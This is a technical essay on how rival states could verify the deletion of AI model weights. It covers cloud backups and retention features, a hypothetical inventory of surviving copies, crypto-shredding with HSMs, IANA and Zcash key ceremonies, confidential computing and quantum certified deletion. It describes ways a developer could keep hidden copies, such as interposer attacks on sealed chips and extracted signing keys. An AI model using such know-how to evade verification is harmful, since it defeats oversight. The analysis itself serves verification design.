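For many data centres, destroying the drives may be better than proving that they are full. The memory on AI chips and ordinary working memory lose their contents when the power is off, though not instantly. Wei and colleagues cite "cold boot" attacks that recovered data from memory chips after power-down. A verifier could disconnect the machines, wait, and watch someone shred every drive. The verifier would then not have to trust any drive's controller. The developer would have to buy new drives but would keep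 the AI chips, which cost far more.

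## Copies left in cloud storage, snapshots and backups

A verifier can watch a developer shred its own drives, but developers often also keep copies of a model on a cloud provider's drives, which also hold other customers' files. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, spreads data over many disks, so Microsoft can't take disks out of service just because they hold one customer's data that should not be there, according to its *Data security Q&A with John Molesky, Azure Security Engineering* (2017). The developer has to delete these copies by sending commands to the provider's software, which is designed in large part to avoid losing files.

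### What a delete command does

If the weights are stored as one file in a bucket (a named container for files in cloud storage) and an engineer deletes that file, the provider's system removes it from the index it uses to find data, and every ordinary request for the file then fails. Microsoft's *Azure guidance for secure isolation* states that customers can therefore "verify directly that the data has been deleted", but it offers "no guarantee when particular data will be gone from physical storage".

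Both statements are accurate because the index and the disks change at different times. Azure adds new data to the end of a log file instead of overwriting old data in place. A background program later works through the oldest log, copies whatever is still in use to the current one, and deletes the old log. Even then, the old data stays on the disk until new data overwrites it. In 2017 Microsoft said this delay "is rarely more than two days". The isolation guidance that Microsoft (2020) announced gives no figure.

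The deletion command also has to reach the other copies. Microsoft's geo-redundant option keeps six copies of a file, three in one region and three in another hundreds of miles away. The second region deletes its copies a little after the first. The delay should be short, since Microsoft now sells an option that guarantees synchronization within 15 minutes (imanihall, 2025).

To save space, a provider may use erasure coding instead of storing full copies. The system splits the file into pieces, computes extra pieces from them, and spreads all the pieces across different machines, so it can rebuild the file if some machines fail. One leftover piece would contain only a small part of the weights, but a large enough set of pieces could be used to rebuild the whole file.

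Backups take the longest to clear. Google takes daily, weekly and monthly snapshots of whole storage systems for disaster recovery (Google Cloud, 2024). Each snapshot preserves the data as it was at that moment, including files that customers later delete. Google stops copying a deleted file into new snapshots and waits for the old ones to expire. If it restored a data centre from an old snapshot before then, the weights could come back and someone would have to delete them again. Google can also destroy a file's encryption key, which makes the copies in backups unreadable before they expire.

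### Why companies make deletion difficult

In September 2024, an engineer at a Beijing company logged in to a computer cluster that his employer had told his department to stop using. He opened another department's folder, entered a command to delete everything in it, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before colleagues stopped it. The folder held several AI models the company had developed, along with their training data. The deletion affected about 89 terabytes and halted the other department's projects. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal in June 2026, according to Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), which calls this Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

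Sina does not report whether the company recovered any of the models, so the case is not evidence about recovery from backups. The halted projects suggest that the company had no backup it could switch to at once. The compensation of just over 204,000 yuan seems small for the permanent loss of several models, but the court may have counted only some of the losses.

The case does show why a careful company pays for storage that resists deletion. Google turned on soft delete for every bucket in March 2024 because accidental and malicious deletion were among the main worries in its customer surveys. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* explains that a deleted file disappears from normal listings, but its owner can restore it for seven days by default, or for up to 90 if they choose. Nobody can shorten that period after the file is deleted, so an owner who sincerely wants it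 gone sooner has to turn the feature off first.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers versioning, which keeps older versions of each file. With versioning on, an ordinary delete command removes nothing and only puts a placeholder called a delete marker on top of the file, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning*. Anyone who then requests the file gets a "404 Not Found" error, but the owner can recover the whole file by deleting the marker. To remove the file permanently, the owner has to specify the exact version. An automatic rule that expires the current version also only adds a marker, according to AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket*, so the owner needs another rule to remove older versions.

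A retention lock goes further. AWS's Object Lock, for example, prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a file for a fixed period, or indefinitely. Companies use these locks partly to comply with regulations that require unalterable records. A legal hold has a similar effect but lasts until someone lifts it, and companies typically use one to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. A developer facing a lawsuit from rights holders over its training data might therefore have a legal duty to keep weights that a treaty required it to destroy. An engineer could also miss the lock, because an ordinary delete command on a locked file adds a marker and reports success. Only an attempt to delete the protected version returns an error.

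Some companies also keep backups on tape, in a vault with no network connection. This prevents an attacker who takes over the company's systems from erasing the backups, but it also means the company's own engineers can't erase them until someone fetches the tapes.

All of this is good practice, and a verifier should not treat it as a sign of bad faith. But it makes recovering deleted files an ordinary service. AWS publishes the commands for it, and Google Cloud estimates that its system can restore about 10 million files an hour.

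### How long the copies last

The limits in the providers' own documents depend on what the customer deletes.

| Provider and date of document | What the customer deletes | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, May 2024 | Any customer data | Google aims to mark it within 24 hours, may keep it recoverable for up to 30 days, generally clears active systems in about two months, and clears backups within 180 days |
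| Google Cloud, 2024 | A file in a bucket with soft delete | The owner can restore it for 7 days by default, 90 at most |
| AWS, undated | A file in a bucket with versioning | The older version stays until the owner or an expiry rule removes it |
| AWS, undated | Files under an expiry rule | AWS marks them in a daily run and takes several days to delete them physically |
| Microsoft, first published 2020 | A file | It leaves the index at once, with no time limit for the disks |
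| Microsoft, first published 2020 | A storage account | Microsoft keeps it recoverable for two weeks |
| Microsoft, first published 2020 | A whole subscription | Microsoft keeps the data for 90 days and deletes it within another 90 |

Google and Microsoft both set a 180-day period for deletion, but Google counts from the request to delete and Microsoft from the end of the subscription. For the first 90 days of Microsoft's period, a developer that closed its account without deleting its files could still retrieve all of them. Microsoft advises customers who don't want this to delete the files individually before ending the subscription. For covered services, Microsoft also commits by contract to delete cached and backup copies by the end of the 180 days.

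A deletion agreement would have to allow for these delays. If the parties gave each other 30 days to delete a model, an honest developer could send every deletion command on time and still have copies in a provider's backups five months after the deadline.

How much those copies matter depends on who can reach them. Cloud customers can't read the physical disks, so a developer that rents its storage would need the provider's help to recover old blocks or raw backups. A developer that runs its own storage, as Google does for its Gemini models, would need no outside help. Google's 180-day commitment covers only data that customers and users have supplied.

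### An inventory for one model

A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, illustrates how many copies a developer might have to deal with. One copy of the model takes up one terabyte, about the size Barnett gives for the top open models. A training checkpoint takes up 14 terabytes because, for each weight, it stores a two-byte working value, a more precise four-byte value, and two four-byte running averages that the training program uses to decide how much to change the weight next.

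Training takes 90 days, and the developer keeps one checkpoint from each day, along with the final weights, in a main store that holds six copies of every file. To serve the model, the developer runs 200 groups of chips, each with the weights in its memory and on a local drive for quick restarts. Ten data centres each keep three copies of a cached file. Two cloud partners each have six copies of a file and 50 serving groups of their own. Five evaluation teams each keep three copies of the weights in their own buckets. Two sets of tapes hold the final checkpoint.

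The developer then decides in good faith to delete the model. Its engineers send an ordinary delete command for every file they know of and wipe the serving machines, and the partners permanently delete their copies. But the main store has versioning turned on, with no rule for removing older versions, and the final weights are under a retention lock that has a year left. Nobody remembers the tapes or the bucket that belonged to a disbanded evaluation team.

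| Where the copies are | Copies at the start | Terabytes at the start | Copies left after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily checkpoints | 540 | 7,560 | 540 |
| Final weights in the main store | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Developer's serving machines | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Regional caches | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Cloud partners | 212 | 212 | 0 |
| Evaluation teams | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Tapes | 2 | 28 | 2 |
| **Total** | **1,205** | **8,251** | **551** |

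Almost half the copies survive, and they contain 92% of the data. The count excludes the providers' own backups, which would add more copies during the 180 days. The zeros are also slightly optimistic, because they are correct only if wiping the local drives reached every hidden cell and the providers kept to their time limits.

A single setting accounts for 540 of the 551 surviving copies, and an engineer who noticed it could set a rule to delete the older versions within days. Someone can fetch the tapes, and the lock will eventually expire. The forgotten bucket is a harder problem because the developer unknowingly left it out of its declared inventory, so its three copies would remain even after every declared copy was gone.

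Early checkpoints would be far weaker than the finished model. But a developer that kept only the checkpoint from day 80, along with its code and training data, could resume training and finish the model again with about a ninth of the original compute. An agreement that named only the final weights would not require the developer to delete that checkpoint.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor with read access to the developer's cloud accounts could find most of these leftovers if it searched by more than the file's name. At AWS, a query for a deleted file in a versioned bucket returns "404 Not Found", but adding the old version's ID returns the file's details. The account owner can also list all versions or order an inventory of the whole bucket. Google Cloud reports how many bytes each bucket holds in live, older and soft-deleted files. A leftover terabyte would stand out in a bucket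 that should be empty, but could easily go unnoticed among thousands of terabytes of other data.

Deleting the bucket itself is better evidence than deleting the files in it. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips and storage, does not let a customer delete a bucket until it contains no current files, older versions, delete markers or unfinished uploads. Software uploads large files in pieces, so if the upload of a one-terabyte model fails near the end, nearly all the weights may remain in storage without appearing in the normal list of files. But if soft delete was on, Google can help a customer recreate a deleted bucket and restore its contents.

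Access logs can show who has read the weights, if the developer turned logging on and kept the records. The auditor would have to match each full download to a known machine, which could be slow because every serving group that loads the model from storage reads the whole file. The logs also do not show whether a reader later made another copy.

A storage bill of zero shows that deletion has begun, but copies may still exist. AWS stops charging for a file when it marks the file for deletion, days before physically deleting it. Google charges for a file during the soft-delete period, but its time limit for deleting backups is much longer.

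The auditor has to rely on the provider's word for anything below the level of the customer's account, because customers can't see when the system overwrites a block or which backups contain it. Providers do have controls that outsiders examine. Microsoft keeps records of the disks it destroys, reviews them as part of its audits, and publishes audit reports on its Service Trust Portal. Google Cloud tracks every storage device by barcode from purchase to destruction. A large provider that faked these records would put its whole cloud business at risk. But such audits test whether the provider follows its procedures in general, so they don't establish that one customer's file has left every disk.

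A verifier could ask the provider for a more specific statement that lists the developer's accounts, any locks or legal holds on them, the date the weights left active storage and the date the last backup containing them expired. Some of the records needed probably exist already, since Google's system waits for each of its products to acknowledge the deletion of a customer's project.

Such a statement would be stronger evidence than the developer's own. It would be weaker if the provider also sold access to the model, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Fable 5, and very weak if the developer owned the data centre. A provider can also report only on accounts it knows belong to the developer. If an employee had rented a storage bucket under another name, both the provider's statement and the developer's inventory would omit it.

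## Destroying the encryption key instead of the weights

Crypto-shredding deletes data by destroying the encryption key and leaving the encrypted files where they are. It appeals to a verifier because it also works on copies that nobody has found, such as encrypted weights in a forgotten storage bucket. The verifier has to confirm that one 32-byte key is gone instead of hunting for every terabyte-sized file.

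### How a key can erase a backup tape

Boneh and Lipton devised the method for backup tapes in *A Revocable Backup System* (1996). At the time, deleting a file usually left copies on old tapes, and an operator would have had to mount each tape to remove them. Their system encrypts each chosen file with its own random key as it writes the file to tape. Erasing the key later makes every taped copy useless, so no one has to mount the tapes.

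The keys need a backup too, because a disk crash that destroyed them would make all the tapes unreadable. But a tape that held the keys in readable form would preserve keys that users later delete. The system therefore collects the file keys in one key-file and encrypts the taped copy with a master key that never goes onto tape. At every backup, it makes a new master key and erases the old one. After a user deletes a file's key, someone could still recover it from the last taped key-file until the next backup, which comes within 24 hours if backups run daily.

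Destroying the master key alone would not have erased everything, because the working key-file stayed readable on the disk. A stricter key hierarchy stores the file keys only in encrypted form. The master key decrypts the file keys, which decrypt the files. Destroying the master key then makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups and copies that a cloud provider keeps for another six months.

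Within months, Tim May, a regular on the Cypherpunks mailing list, objected that "keys = data", so the method only moves the problem from one set of data to another (quoted in Back (1996), *"Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers*). He expected many internet providers to keep backups of the disk with the keys on it. Radia Perlman, who worked on the same problem at Sun Microsystems, writes in *File System Design with Assured Delete* that it is difficult to keep keys safe for a set time and then destroy every copy, and proposes giving the job to a specialised outside service.

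May's objection is stronger against a dishonest owner than against a careless one. A 32-byte key can be written on a slip of paper as 64 characters, so a stolen key is even easier to hide than a portable drive. However, a key is also small enough to be kept, for as long as it exists, inside one device that never outputs it. A model's weights can't be kept this way because they have to be spread over many chips to be usable.

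### Three conditions for a model's weights

Boneh and Lipton wanted only the operating system to know the keys, so that not even a file's owner could use them after deletion. A developer that claims to have deleted a model controls its own operating systems and could read the keys out of them. For crypto-shredding to convince a rival, three things have to be true:

1. Tamper-resistant hardware made the key.
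2. The key never left that hardware in a form the developer could use.
3. No unencrypted copy of the weights ever left the protected area.

The usual hardware for the first two is a hardware security module (HSM), a sealed box that makes keys, stores them and does calculations with them inside. Other computers send it a request and get back the result, but not the key. An HSM can also wipe its keys on command, which is called zeroization, and better HSMs also wipe them when someone tries to open the case.

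The second condition is hard to keep because an owner who can't copy a key can lose it, and with it everything the key protects. In April 2023 IANA, the organisation that looks after the internet's central registries, learned that the maker of its HSMs was leaving the business. According to IANA's notice, reproduced in the forum thread *DNS Security and Key Ceremonies*, the devices had no function for moving a key to another manufacturer's HSM. IANA could easily make a new key, but a developer in the same position might lose a model that had taken months to train. The developer would want backups of the key, so the verifier would have to keep track of every one.

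The third condition is the hardest to meet because a chip has to multiply by the unencrypted weights. It is possible to compute on encrypted numbers, but current methods are far too slow for a frontier model. So the weights exist unencrypted somewhere in the developer's building throughout training and whenever the model runs.

### Sealing the chips that run the model

The proposed answer is confidential computing, in which a chip isolates part of its memory and encrypts data that leaves it, so that the machine's operator can't read the data while the chip is using it. Each chip usually comes from the factory with a secret signing key. When the machine starts, the hardware takes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs a report containing that hash. Whoever holds the decryption key for the weights checks the report and releases the key only if the chip is genuine and running the agreed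 software. The machine then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. This exchange, called remote attestation, would let a rival state approve the software on a machine thousands of kilometres away.

Nvidia sells AI chips with this feature. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, the design assumes an attacker who may have physical access to the machine, control its operating system, and read or alter the traffic between the ordinary processor and the AI chip. The study also shows that the AI chip can't provide the protection alone, because all the sensitive code and data sit in a protected part of the ordinary processor's memory before they go to the AI chip. If someone breaks the processor's protection, the weights may leak before they reach the AI chip.

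Researchers published attacks in 2025 and 2026 that let someone with physical access break some of these protections. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists two of them, *TEE.fail* and *Battering RAM*. Both use an interposer, a small circuit on the connection between a processor and its memory, and the title of the second describes it as low-cost. These results show that a sealed chip can seem secure until someone probes it in a new way. They don't show that sealed chips are impossible, since manufacturers may well fix particular weaknesses in later products.

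Most customers of confidential computing worry about hackers, or about a dishonest cloud employee who might have brief physical access to a server. In a deletion agreement, the potential attacker owns the machines. It can take as long as it likes to dismantle them, destroy as many as it likes for practice, and hire the country's best hardware engineers. MIRI warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and that current protections aren't designed to stop such an attacker from extracting a chip's private key.

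An extracted signing key would be particularly damaging. The developer could use it to pass off an unprotected computer as a sealed one, and the other states would then release the weights' decryption key to it. Even without a signing key, the developer would need to break into only a few machines. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips has about 12,500 servers if each holds eight chips. A one-terabyte model fits on 16 H100s, so breaking into two of those servers could be enough to copy the whole model.

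### How IANA destroys an old root key

Key ceremonies address the first two conditions, and the best documented are IANA's. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and a security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. Those signatures form a chain that ends at a single root key. Anyone with a copy of its private half could sign false answers for the top level of the domain name system.

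IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires an HSM to make and hold the key, at two secure sites in Virginia and California. At each site, seven outsiders called Crypto Officers control the credentials that activate the HSM, and at least three must take part each time. None may be affiliated with ICANN, which oversees IANA, or with Verisign, which publishes the root zone. The same policy sets the PIN of every smartcard to 11223344, so the protection comes from who has the cards and who is in the room.

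The root key leaves the HSM only in encrypted form, on backup smartcards or backup HSMs. On the older devices, a storage master key encrypts the backups, and IANA splits that key into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. A standard way to split a key is to treat it as the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and to give each holder another point on the curve. If the curve is a straight line, two points determine it, but one point gives no information about where it crosses the axis. A curve with more bends takes more points to determine. When *k* of *n* shares can rebuild a key, it becomes unrecoverable from the shares once *n* − *k* + 1 holders have destroyed theirs, which means three holders in the five-of-seven case.

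When a newer root key replaces an old one, IANA keeps the old one for at least 30 days. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) then calls for a ceremony with at least nine people. An administrator runs it from a written script, two internal witnesses attest that everyone followed the script, and two further people each open one safe. Nobody may hold the combinations to both. Three Crypto Officers and a system administrator make up the rest, and outside witnesses may watch. The script has to include these steps:

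1. Activate the HSM.
2. Delete the old key from it.
3. Check that the HSM no longer lists the key.
4. If necessary, make new backups that contain only current keys.
5. Destroy every backup that contains the old key.
6. Deactivate the HSM.

IANA did this with the first root key, made in 2010. It deleted the key in Virginia on 16 May 2019, at *Root KSK Ceremony 37*, and in California on 14 August, at *Root KSK Ceremony 38*, so the key remained intact in California for 90 days after the first deletion. Some engineers had asked IANA to keep it in case it could somehow help computers that had been offline for years. Prangnell (2019) announced in *Retention of the 2010 KSK* that IANA would delete it anyway. The key had been marked as revoked in the root zone four months before the first deletion, so by then a stolen copy would have been of little use. Since some engineers wanted to keep even a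 revoked key, a verifier should expect far more pressure to keep a working model.

IANA also destroys old HSMs, most recently at a ceremony on 12 August 2026. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the planned script, the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the machines' logs, and a certificate that the critical components of two HSMs were destroyed. Anyone can use these records to check that the people in the room followed the script, but the records don't show what happens inside the HSM. When its screen shows that the key is gone, viewers have to trust the device. They trust it because IANA bought it through a controlled process, kept it in sealed bags and safes, and had witnesses watch it from the day it made the key.

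### Zcash and the one honest participant

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom. Its first version needed a set of public numbers, and the calculation that produced them also produced a private key. Anyone with that key could have created counterfeit coins, so the company behind Zcash wanted to be sure that nobody ever had it.

In October 2016, six participants in six places each used their own private piece to make one piece of the public numbers, then destroyed the private piece. Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* explains that an attacker would have needed all six private pieces, so the full private key could never exist if even one participant really destroyed theirs. In the formula above, *k* and *n* are both six, so only one participant needed to be honest.

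The participants also tried to leave evidence. They bought new computers, removed the radios before switching the machines on, and never connected them to a network. They moved messages in and out on write-once discs, so an intruder could not have erased the traces afterwards. The organisers posted a hash chain of all the messages on Twitter and in the Bitcoin blockchain. Yet the company concedes there was "no way that we can actually prove" that it did as it claimed, since all six participants could have colluded and staged the videos.

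Peter Todd, one of the six, did his part on a laptop in a foil-lined box while he drove across British Columbia. He later became one of the ceremony's harshest critics. In *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*, Todd points out that all six started their computers from the same DVD, which held hundreds of megabytes of software that nobody could reasonably check by hand. A single malicious change could have leaked all six private pieces while six honest people believed they had destroyed them. He doesn't claim that this happened. But his criticism means that one honest participant is enough only if that participant's computer does what they think it does.

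The 2016 method required the organisers to name the participants in advance, which kept the group small. Pruden and Matlala (2021) note that critics objected to this. For a second ceremony, in 2018, Zcash used a method that let people come and go, and Todd recalls about 60 taking part. More participants make collusion less likely, though they help less if they all run the same program. According to Willems's *Trusted setup ceremonies*, Zcash's later Halo 2 system needs no ceremony. Model developers can't similarly avoid creating the weights, because the weights are what they paid for, whereas Zcash's private key was an unwanted by-product.

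### A ceremony for weights among rival states

Suppose that four rival states, A, B, C and D, agree that a company in A may train a new model on sealed chips. Each state makes one share of the master key in its own HSM, and a chip needs all four shares to decrypt anything. Each part of this hypothetical arrangement has a precedent in IANA's or Zcash's ceremonies. The table describes the process from the perspective of a witness from state B.

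| Step | What the witness learns | What the witness has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The states pick HSMs and chips at random from a larger batch and dismantle the rest | The dismantled devices match the agreed design | The devices in use match it too |
| Each state builds the software from the agreed source code and compares hashes | All four states have the same program | The program has no hidden flaw |
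| Each state makes its own key share | B's share is random and B has the only copy | Nothing about the other shares, as long as B's is safe |
| The company trains and runs the model | The chips' signed reports match the agreed software | The reports are genuine, and nobody has read the weights or the combined key out of a chip |
| The machines save encrypted checkpoints | The files look like random noise | The files use the agreed key and not a second one that the company knows |
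| The company switches off the machines and each state destroys its share | B's share is gone | Nobody extracted the combined key or the weights earlier |

The random choice in the first step gives only limited protection. If the states buy 20 HSMs, dismantle 16 and use four, a single rigged device has a one in five chance of ending up in use. A supplier that rigged all 20 would be more likely to be caught, provided that the inspectors could recognise a rigged chip.

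The last step gives B unusually good evidence because B made, guarded and destroyed its own share, and the other three shares are useless without it. B can therefore serve as its own honest participant, even if A secretly copied A's share. The same is true of C and D. No other way of deleting a model on ordinary computers gives a rival state something it can confirm entirely for itself.

But B can confirm only the end of the process. The chips have to combine all four shares to run the model, so A's machines hold the complete key the whole time it is running. If A's engineers read out the key or copied the weights at any point during those months, A could still recover the weights after B destroyed its share. B would see the same process whether or not A had kept a copy. The outcome therefore depends on the fourth step, where the recent attacks on confidential computing do the most harm.

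The states could make up for weak chips by guarding them. IANA never lets anyone be alone in its ceremony room, and the four states could apply the same rule to the data centre. Foreign guards would be present whenever someone opened a server, which would make it hard to fit an interposer. The rule would be expensive in a building with thousands of servers, where parts fail often, and A might reasonably worry that the guards would steal the weights. The states would also have to enforce it continuously from the first day of training to the last shutdown. If they did, guarding the chips seems more convincing than relying on the chips alone, although most of the assurance would then come from the guards.

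A would also have to accept that each of its rivals could switch the model off. If all four shares are necessary, B can stop the model at its next restart by refusing to take part, and a fire in B's vault could destroy the model for good. A might prefer a split in which any two shares are enough. It would then take three states to block the model, but it would also take three honest states to destroy the key, and A could keep the model by conspiring with one other state. If *k* of *n* shares are necessary, both numbers are *n* − *k* + 1, so A can't protect itself against a veto without making the deletion less certain. Storing the shares as quantum states, which nobody can copy, might ease the problem, but the chips would still have to work with ordinary weights.

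### Why the key has to come before the training

In the hypothetical inventory of a trillion-weight model, 551 of 1,205 copies survived the developer's attempt to delete them all. If the developer had encrypted every saved file from the first day and allowed decryption only inside sealed chips, destroying one master key would have made all 551 useless, including those on the forgotten tapes.

If the developer adopts the same system the day after training ends, it can encrypt the files it knows about and destroy the key flawlessly, but the tapes will still contain readable weights, as will any drive that an engineer took home. Destroying the key would still help an honest developer clear its backups quickly, but a rival state would learn almost nothing from it about hidden copies.

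The difficulty also affects some future models. Developers often build a new model by training an old one further. If the old model was ever stored unencrypted, sealed chips can protect only what the further training adds, and anyone with an unencrypted copy of the old model still has all its capabilities. To protect the whole model with the key, the developer would have to start again from random weights inside the sealed facility and pay for the full training run a second time.

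## Quantum certificates of deletion

Unlike an ordinary key, a key in quantum form can't be secretly copied. Its holder can therefore produce a deletion certificate that would be almost impossible to produce while keeping the data. This works for a file that stays sealed from the day the holder receives it, but not for a model that the holder runs.

### Why nobody can copy an unknown qubit

A qubit is the quantum version of a bit. A sender can make one by setting the polarisation of a single photon, which is the direction in which its light wave vibrates. In the upright (computational) basis, horizontal stands for 0 and vertical for 1. In the diagonal (Hadamard) basis, a 45-degree tilt one way stands for 0 and the other way for 1. A receiver who measures in the basis the sender used gets the right bit. Measuring in the other basis gives a random result and resets the photon to match it, which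 destroys the original bit.

The receiver can't get around this by copying the photon and measuring one copy each way, because the no-cloning theorem rules out any machine that copies unknown quantum states. A machine that copies upright photons correctly turns |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. A diagonal photon is an equal combination of the two upright ones, (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine acts on each part of the combination separately and turns the diagonal photon into (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Two true copies would be (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2, which is a different state.

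The theorem restricts only someone who doesn't know how the qubit was made, so the sender, who does know, can make as many copies as she likes.

### A four-qubit example

Broadbent and Islam use this in an encryption scheme that mixes the two bases. In a toy version, Alice uses four photons to send Bob the one-bit message 1. She picks two at random to carry the message and uses the other two as checks.

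| | Photon 1 | Photon 2 | Photon 3 | Photon 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | message | check | check | message |
| Basis | upright | diagonal | diagonal | upright |
| Random bit Alice writes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob's result if he deletes (all diagonal) | random | 0 | 1 | random |
| Bob's result if he measures all upright | 1 | random | random | 0 |

Alice works out the parity of the two message photons, which is 1 because an odd number of them hold a 1. She adds the parity and another random bit, also 1, to her message and drops the carry, so 1 + 1 + 1 gives 1. Bob receives this masked bit and the photons. Alice keeps the list of bases, the check bits and the extra random bit as the key.

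If Alice later sends Bob the key, he measures photons 1 and 4 in the upright basis, recovers the parity and unmasks the message. If she asks him to delete the message instead, he measures all four photons in the diagonal basis and sends her the resulting bits, perhaps 0011, as the certificate. Alice compares only the second and third bits with her check bits, and accepts because they match. Bob's measurement has destroyed the bits in photons 1 and 4, so even with the key he could only guess the parity.

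To cheat, Bob needs to measure the message photons in one basis and the check photons in the other, but he doesn't know which are which. If he measures every photon upright and guesses the check bits, he passes one time in four. He does better by measuring every photon at an angle halfway between the two bases, which gives the right bit about 85% of the time whichever basis Alice used. He then passes both checks 73% of the time and gets the parity right 75% of the time.

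Four photons are therefore far too few. With 100 of each kind, the halfway method would pass every check about once in eight million attempts, and it would guess the parity barely better than chance. Real equipment introduces errors, so Alice has to tolerate some wrong check bits, but she can set the limit below the 15% or so that this method gets wrong. The full scheme also corrects errors and replaces the parity with a hash, so that partial knowledge of the photons doesn't help Bob.

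To cover every possible cheat, Broadbent and Islam use an uncertainty relation. For *n* qubits, and leaving out a small error term, it states that

H_min(X | E) + H_max(Z | Z′) ≥ *n*

X is the outcome that upright measurements would have given, and E is whatever the cheater has kept. Z is the outcome that diagonal measurements would give, and Z′ is the certificate. Each term measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. A nearly perfect certificate makes the second term small, so the first must be close to *n*, which means the cheater knows almost nothing about the message photons.

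### What the certificate guarantees

The formal definition is a game between Alice and an adversary with unlimited computing power:

1. The adversary chooses a message.
2. Alice secretly encrypts either that message (*b* = 1) or a string of zeros of the same length (*b* = 0).
3. The adversary receives the encrypted message and returns a certificate.
4. Alice hands over the key, and the adversary guesses which of the two she encrypted.

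Let *p_b* be the probability that Alice accepts the certificate *and* the adversary guesses "message". The scheme is secure if |*p*₀ − *p*₁| is negligible for every adversary, meaning it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the security parameter λ grows. In practice, λ sets how many qubits the scheme uses. Informally, security means that once Bob has given a valid certificate, he can't recover the message even with the key.

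The "and" in the definition means that it limits the chance of Alice holding a valid certificate while Bob still has the message. Bob could read everything, guess all the check bits and very occasionally be right, so the definition allows this outcome but requires it to be extremely rare.

The holder must also delete before receiving the key, because someone who already has the key can read the message and still produce a perfect certificate. In the toy version, this is possible because the key contains the check bits. Broadbent and Islam point out that the problem is general, since a holder with the key could decrypt without disturbing the quantum state.

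### Stronger guarantees and lower costs

*Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (Dey and Safavi-Naini, 2026) notes that Broadbent and Islam's scheme needs a new key for every message, and that each key must be at least as long as the message. To encrypt a terabyte of weights, Alice would have to guard a key larger than a terabyte.

In *Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, Bartusek and Khurana removed this burden with a general method. Alice encrypts the list of bases and the masked bit with an existing encryption scheme and sends them with the photons. The method works with public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt but only the key's owner can decrypt, and with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data without decrypting it.

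The recipe also gives "everlasting" security, which means that the cheater's computing power has to be limited only until the certificate arrives. After that, no amount of computing recovers the message. Before deletion, an unlimited computer could break the encryption, find the bases and read the photons, but breaking the encryption no longer helps once Bob has measured the photons the wrong way.

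Schemes of this kind needed a number of qubits proportional to λ for each bit of the message. If λ is 128, a common choice, and each unit of λ requires one qubit, a terabyte would need about 10^15 qubits. Chung and colleagues reduce this to little more than one qubit per bit for long messages, or about 8 × 10^12 qubits for a terabyte.

### A sender with only classical equipment

*Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, September 2026) describes a form of certified deletion that a sender can use with an ordinary computer. The sender gives the holder a public function that maps two different inputs to each output. Only the sender has the secret needed to recover both inputs from an output.

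The holder's quantum computer runs the function on a combination of many inputs at once and measures the output. This leaves a combination of the two inputs that give that output. The holder then proves that it knows one of them, using a protocol that leaves the combination intact. A further measurement puts a plus or minus sign between the two inputs. The sender can work out this sign and uses it to mask the message. To delete the message, the holder measures the combination, which destroys the sign and yields one of the inputs as the certificate. Anyone can check the certificate by running the public function on it.

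This approach gives up everlasting security. The sender and holder exchange only ordinary messages, which fully determine the quantum state and which nobody can be forced to delete. Someone who kept them and later had enough computing power could recover the data despite a valid certificate. The guarantee therefore depends on the difficulty of learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently. The holder also needs a quantum computer, whereas Broadbent and Islam's scheme requires only equipment to prepare and measure single qubits.

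### How far experiments have come

Researchers at the University of Ottawa gave the first demonstration in *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi, 2023). They sent single photons across a laboratory setup and measured how often the receiver got the wrong result. With two possible values per photon, 0.96% of results were wrong, well below the 11% at which the protocol stops working. With four and eight values, the error rates were 2.4% and 7.2%. From the two-value results, they calculated that each message photon could carry 0.84 bits.

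Their setup detected about 1,000 photons a second. Ignoring the check photons, sending a 32-byte key at that rate would take less than a second, and sending a terabyte would take about 300 years. But the receiver could not store the photons, so he had to decide whether to read or delete each one as it arrived, which makes a certificate of little use.

Storage is the harder problem. *Quantum cryptography integrating an optical quantum memory* (Mamann, Nieddu et al., 2025) reports the first cryptographic protocol to include a quantum memory, a cloud of laser-cooled caesium atoms. The team tested unforgeable quantum money, which uses the same two-basis encoding. The memory returned about 77% of the light after one microsecond, and they calculate that the protocol would stay secure with storage of up to six microseconds. CNRS's *A quantum cryptography protocol incorporating quantum memory* describes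 such memories as mature enough to envisage practical uses, which may be true for networks. Keeping a key for 90 days would require storing it more than a trillion times longer than six microseconds. Mamann and colleagues expect that known methods could extend the storage time of their type of memory to nearly a second.

The light source can also weaken the guarantee. Mamann and colleagues used faint laser pulses, some of which contain several identical photons, so a cheater could keep one and pass on another. The error limits they set take this into account.

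### A short key for a large file

A developer could encrypt a terabyte of weights with an ordinary cipher and put only the 32-byte key into quantum form, which would take about 33,000 qubits at 128 qubits per bit. Deleting those qubits would be a form of crypto-shredding, with a certificate to show that the holder had not secretly kept the key.

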